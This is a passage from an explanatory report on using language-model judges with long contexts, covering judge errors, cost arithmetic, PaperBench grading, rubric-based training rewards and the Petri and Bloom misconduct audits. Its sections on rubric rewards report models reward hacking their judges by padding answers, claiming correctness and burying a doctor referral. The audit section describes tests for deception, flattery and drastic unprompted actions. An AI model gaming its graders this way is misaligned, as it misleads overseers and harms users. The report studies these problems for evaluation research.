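Other additions to the prompt can change verdicts. When Gemini judged HaluEval answers without the source, hiding the question raised its balanced accuracy from 64.5% to 79.0%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and compare the candidate answer with it, though the two prompts also differed in wording. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi found that showing judges the reasoning behind an answer changed their verdicts substantially and affected weaker and stronger judges differently.

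### Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback

Mistaken complaints do more harm if a model revises its answer in response. Kumar and colleagues had smaller models revise their own outputs after feedback from Gemini. They then scored the revisions without a judge, using IFEval, which tests whether a response follows checkable instructions such as a length limit, and GSM8K, which contains arithmetic word problems.

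| Feedback | IFEval instructions followed | HaluEval questions correct | GSM8K problems correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No feedback, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact results from a checker or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the uninformed judge led the models to correct 90 violations of instructions but to break 331 instructions they had followed. Without feedback, they corrected 98 violations and broke 56 instructions they had followed. In a test with repeated rounds of uninformed feedback, the share of instructions followed fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

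The IFEval judge had seen only the response, an unusually severe restriction. In a more realistic version, it also saw the user's request with the requirements on format, length and wording removed. The share of instructions followed still fell by 8 points.

HaluEval is closest to the charity's case because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Accuracy fell by about 4 points after the judge's feedback and by 3 points when the model was only told to revise, so revising itself may explain most of the loss.

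The choice of judge mattered more here than in the claim-checking test. When the judge was shown the source, Gemini's feedback raised HaluEval accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be chance, while Claude Haiku 4.5's raised it by 15.7 points. Without the source, Haiku's feedback lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

### Replaced documents and incomplete records

An answer can quote a rule accurately and still be wrong because a later rule replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice such errors. They first tried Indian regulations on rooftop solar power, but their answer key failed their own quality checks. Their main results therefore concern 48 internet technical standards, whose publisher records replacements.

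Each question asks which document specified a technology on a given date, and the candidate answer names one. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but no sentence saying that the new one replaced the old. Some prompts also include a line from an amendment record. The researchers deleted half the replacements from that record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught, counting only cases where the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

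| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record, even though they still had the evidence from both documents. They made no comment on most of the citations they missed. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48.

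When judges were warned that the record had gaps, three of them recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, the same number as with no record. It had flagged none of them when shown the record without the warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning probably made the judges rely on the texts again instead of weighing them against the record. When judges could report a conflict between the texts and the record, Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 items, while the others rarely or never did.

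As with the reference summaries, the judge seems to have relied on a short text that was easy to compare with the answer instead of on better evidence. The cause may be different here, because it is reasonable to trust an official-looking record if nothing suggests it is incomplete.

Legal replacements are often harder to recognize. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes cases where a later act replaces only part of an earlier one, or overrides it without explicitly repealing it. The judges in Shah and colleagues' study also relied on resemblance. With no record, they caught 29 to 33 of 33 replacements with nearly identical titles, but only 2 to 13 of 15 with different titles. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract. The judges read only abstracts, so the study doesn't show whether they could find one outdated clause in a long contract.

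### Judges that search the source

A developer can let the judge search for evidence instead of choosing an excerpt for it in advance. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that retrieve documents, search the web and run programs to check answers.

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives a detailed design for a judge that assesses how an agent uses its memory. The evidence stays outside the prompt, and the judge has two tools. A search tool returns short excerpts, and a reading tool opens the full record or a page of it. Only text opened with the reading tool counts as examined, so a developer can tell evidence the judge read from evidence that only appeared in its search results.

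In *LRBench and Judge-R1*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to search and introduced a benchmark of long-context reasoning. LRBench has over 100,000 items from medicine, law and academic peer review, labeled for whether a model's reasoning violates any of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, bias and fairness, groundedness, helpfulness and harmlessness. The benchmark covers the reasoning as well as the final answer because a correct conclusion can rest on a faulty step. Zhao and colleagues found that leading judges had trouble identifying subtle errors in long contexts.

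Their own judge, Judge-R1, combines reinforcement learning with searches over several turns. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can improve a judge's search queries and its decision about when to stop searching, as well as its verdict. Judge-R1 consistently outperformed single-turn judges across the three fields and six principles.

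That comparison changes both the training and the way the judge reads, unless the single-turn judges had the same training. On LongNovel, training without search raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens by 28 points. A trained judge that reads the full context in one prompt would be the best comparison for measuring the value of search.

Searching doesn't always save tokens either, because the model usually rereads everything so far at each step. Suppose the charity's judge starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 2,000 after each search. Ten steps would take

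10 × 3,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 120,000 tokens

of input, almost three times as many as the single long prompt. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill would be equivalent to about 31,000 tokens. The longest single prompt would have 21,000 tokens, half as many as with all the sources, which could help a judge that loses accuracy on long inputs.

### Full context or excerpts

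Excerpts are cheapest when each claim depends on a single passage. If the charity's answer has 80 claims and each needs three sentences of about 30 tokens, the excerpts total about 7,200 tokens. With the answer and instructions, the prompt would be about 9,700 tokens instead of 42,500. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, it would cost 10 cents instead of 43, not counting retrieval. Shorter prompts also suit small judges such as Kev-4B, which lost accuracy between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens on Long-RewardBench.

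However, retrieval errors add up in the same way as a judge's own errors. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of sound claims when it has the right passage, but retrieval misses that passage for 2% of claims. If the judge flags every claim whose passage is missing, and errors are independent, the chance that a flawless 50-claim answer passes is

(0.99 × 0.98)^50 = 22%

compared with 61% if retrieval were perfect. For the full source to do equally badly, it would have to raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. So excerpts are better for this check only if distraction causes more false alarms than retrieval errors do. Retrieval is most likely to miss passages that use different words or support a claim only indirectly, as when a judge must know that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden.

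An excerpt can also lead a judge to pass a wrong answer. A report might contain the claim that deaths fell by 30% and, three pages later, a note that the figure excludes cyclists. If the retriever supplies only the claim, the judge would approve an answer that applies the figure to all road users. Like a judge with no source, it can't detect a conflict with text it hasn't seen.

The case for full context is strongest when the developer doesn't know in advance which passages matter. To find omissions, the judge needs more than the passages similar to the answer's claims. It also needs the whole collection to find conflicts between reports or to check a claim such as "none of the cities lowered speed limits". To check organization or consistency, it needs the whole candidate answer, but not necessarily the sources.

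A judge given the full context may not use all of it, as GPT-4o's 57.4% balanced accuracy on DiverseSumm's conflicting news articles shows. Giving Gemini only the most relevant sentences did not solve the problem for HaluEval's summaries either. Its balanced accuracy went from 69.2% to 68.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

A developer can combine the two by keeping the full source in the prompt but asking about one claim at a time. Domhan and Zhu found that this largely prevented the loss of accuracy on longer translations. In Kumar and colleagues' test, numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint also reduced false alarms. Checking claims one at a time against the full source would cost the charity about $4 per answer with caching, so a developer might reserve it for important reports and use excerpts for routine checks of figures and quotations.

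## Long-context judges in benchmark grading, training and safety audits

Checking each claim separately against a full source is expensive, but OpenAI grades whole code repositories in much the same way. Other developers use judges' verdicts to train models that write long reports, and Anthropic uses judges to search transcripts for misconduct. This work is good evidence of what judging costs at scale and how it fails in practice, but weaker evidence of error rates, because people check only a small share of the verdicts.

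### Grading code repositories

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent writes a repository of code with a script that runs the experiments, and the researchers run the script on a clean machine. Grading one attempt took human experts tens of hours, so the researchers built a judge to do it.

Each paper's rubric, written with one of the paper's authors, is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. The judge marks only the smallest ones, 8,316 across all papers, as pass or fail. A program then computes the score of each larger requirement as a weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the top of the tree. If a paper has two equally important experiments, and an agent meets every requirement for one and a quarter of those for the other, its score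 is (100 + 25) / 2 = 62.5%.

Each requirement gets its own prompt, which contains the paper, the requirement and files from the repository. If all files of the relevant types fit in the context window with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge gets all of them. Otherwise, the judge receives a list of file names, ranks them by relevance to the requirement, and gets the top-ranked files. It could therefore miss code in a badly named file. Grading one paper takes about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per requirement.

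To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The table shows each model's average F1 score by type of requirement. "Code" means that the code looks correct, "execution" means that the script ran it, and "results" means that the output matches the paper.

| Judge | All | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
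| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini as their judge. It costs far less than the $1,200 they estimate for a human grader, but it did worst on code, where it has to decide whether a program is correct without running it. Agents earned most of their points on code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results, so its overall score of 21.0% depends mostly on the judge's least reliable verdicts. A cheaper version of the benchmark, at about $10 per paper, grades only the code requirements, so its scores depend entirely on those verdicts.

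The benchmark scores also give an upper limit on the judge's rate of false passes. As an agent, o3-mini scored only 2.6%, so if it truly met few requirements, the judge can have passed at most about 3% of the unmet ones, by weight. But most of these were probably easy to reject, because agents often stopped early and a repository without the script automatically fails every execution and results requirement. The low score doesn't show how often the judge would pass subtly wrong code in a nearly complete repository. Starace and colleagues say their judge is less accurate than an expert, and suggest testing such judges on submissions designed to fool them.

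They also tried merging the lower branches of the tree so that the judge scored groups of requirements together. On one submission, this cut the cost to a tenth and changed the score little, but the results were unsatisfactory in other cases.

### Verdicts as training rewards

PaperBench never shows an agent the rubric or the judge's verdicts. When verdicts are used as training rewards, however, the model adapts to them, so if the judge repeatedly makes the same error, training can build that error into the model's behavior.

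*LongReward* (2024) is an early example of using a judge to train models on long contexts. The judge scored answers for helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness, and two models were trained to favor the higher-scoring answers. Their results on long-context tests rose by an average of 4.9% and 5.5%. Human raters also preferred a trained model's answers on all four qualities.

Later work applies rubrics to research reports. For Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, a judge gives an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is

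sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of positive weights

Suppose a rubric for the charity's question gives 3 points for naming each city's main measure and 2 for accurate figures, and subtracts 1 for copying long passages. An answer that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and copies heavily would get (3 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

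GPT-4.1 writes the first criteria after a web search on the question. During training, it compares the model's latest answers and adds criteria, including negative ones that penalize tricks such as copying sources word for word to raise citation scores. The system drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, because it can't help rank them.

This training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. But model judges also grade these benchmarks. The largest gain, 16 points, was on ScholarQA-CS2. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, that benchmark's judge agreed with experts on only about half of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain experts would notice.

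Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean better benchmark results. In one experiment, they replaced the separate rubrics with one general rubric for all questions. The model gained 7.2 points on ScholarQA-CS2 but lost 1.5 to 3.6 points on each of the other three benchmarks, which left its average almost unchanged.

### Higher rewards for worse answers

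To detect a model that has learned to please its judge, researchers can have a stronger judge grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the two scores should be tracked over time. If the training judge is always 10 points too generous, its scores will still rise and fall with the stronger judge's, so a fixed bias can't explain one score rising while the other falls.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with judges of only 1.7 billion parameters got very high scores from those judges as training went on, while their scores from the much larger GPT-OSS 120B fell. The fall was smaller when the training judge reasoned before giving its verdict.

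Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking criterion by criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and counted how often GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected that credit.

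With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

Part of the rise may come from GPT-4o-mini changing its verdict at random on some borderline criteria. These changes would keep appearing as new credit, and their share would grow once the trained model stopped making real progress. But random changes can't explain why the average score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Between steps 200 and 450, the trained model also lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, a separate medical test.

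When the judges wrongly gave credit, the answer often met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. The mix of these errors was similar for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge.

Some problems remained after training with a better judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Strong judges ranked the trained model above the original when they used the rubric, but below it when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so adding material raised the score even if it made the answer worse.

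*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in medical advice. It compares the usual weighted sum with a method that groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The first column of scores uses the kind of criteria the model trained on, and the second uses physician-written criteria that were absent from training.

| Qwen3-4B | Rubric coverage | Physicians' criteria |
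|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever," the model trained with a weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor.

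This can happen with a weighted sum because several easy extras can make up for a missing referral. In tests on the untrained model's answers, naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Cutting the answers by 42% did not improve their scores on the physicians' criteria, so length alone was not the cause.

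DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than physicians, applied both sets of criteria. However, two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The same judges preferred the trained model's writing and dialogue, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could win credit just by claiming to be correct. It regraded them with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required the judge to quote supporting text. In one training run, all eight answers to a question got full marks 41.2% of the time, and in those cases the scores did not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

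None of these experiments shows how the problem changes with very long inputs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, limited answers to 8,192 tokens. A judge that misses more errors in longer texts would give a model more grading mistakes to exploit, but nobody has measured this with contexts of 100,000 tokens.

### Auditing transcripts for misconduct

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri tests whether a model deceives users, flatters them or helps with harmful requests. A researcher describes a scenario in a short instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools, and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model being tested. A judge scores the transcript on each kind of behavior, and Petri then passes the most worrying transcripts to people for review.

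For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all 362 transcripts, giving each tested model 1,086 scores. As in FACTS Grounding, using three judges limits the effect of any one judge's favoritism. The post doesn't report how often the judges agree with human readers. It advises using the scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave.

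A lower score may also reflect a change in the test. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff had to read the transcripts to find the likely reason, which was that the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed or ignored them.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a model shows a particular behavior. Its judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share scoring 7 or more. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 11 judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the humans, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

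With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts cover 12 behaviors, with three or four transcripts for each, so the result can't show whether the judge is reliable on any one behavior. The researchers chose transcripts from the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than on a typical set where most scores are low. They also note that they had refined the judge's prompts by looking at the mistakes of these two Claude models.

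A high correlation also doesn't rule out inflated scores, which would push more transcripts over the cutoff of 7. Gupta and colleagues did compare low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Opus 4.1's scores matched people's most consistently at the low and high ends.

In another test, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviors and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong, frequent behavior, but rare or subtle misconduct is harder to detect. Bloom's conversations are also fairly short, with five turns in two of its four published tests and 15 in the longest. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or whether an agent finished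 a task.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri to test whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that its results will be seen as neutral. The transfer may reduce concerns about a conflict of interest, but it doesn't change the judge's accuracy.

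People who review only the transcripts a judge rates most worrying can find its false alarms but not the misconduct it missed. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 200, and people confirm misconduct in 150, so 75% of the flags were right. If people also read a random 300 of the other 9,800 transcripts and find no misconduct, the true rate among those 9,800 could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The judge could then have missed up to 98 cases, so it may have caught anywhere from 60% to 100% of the misconduct.
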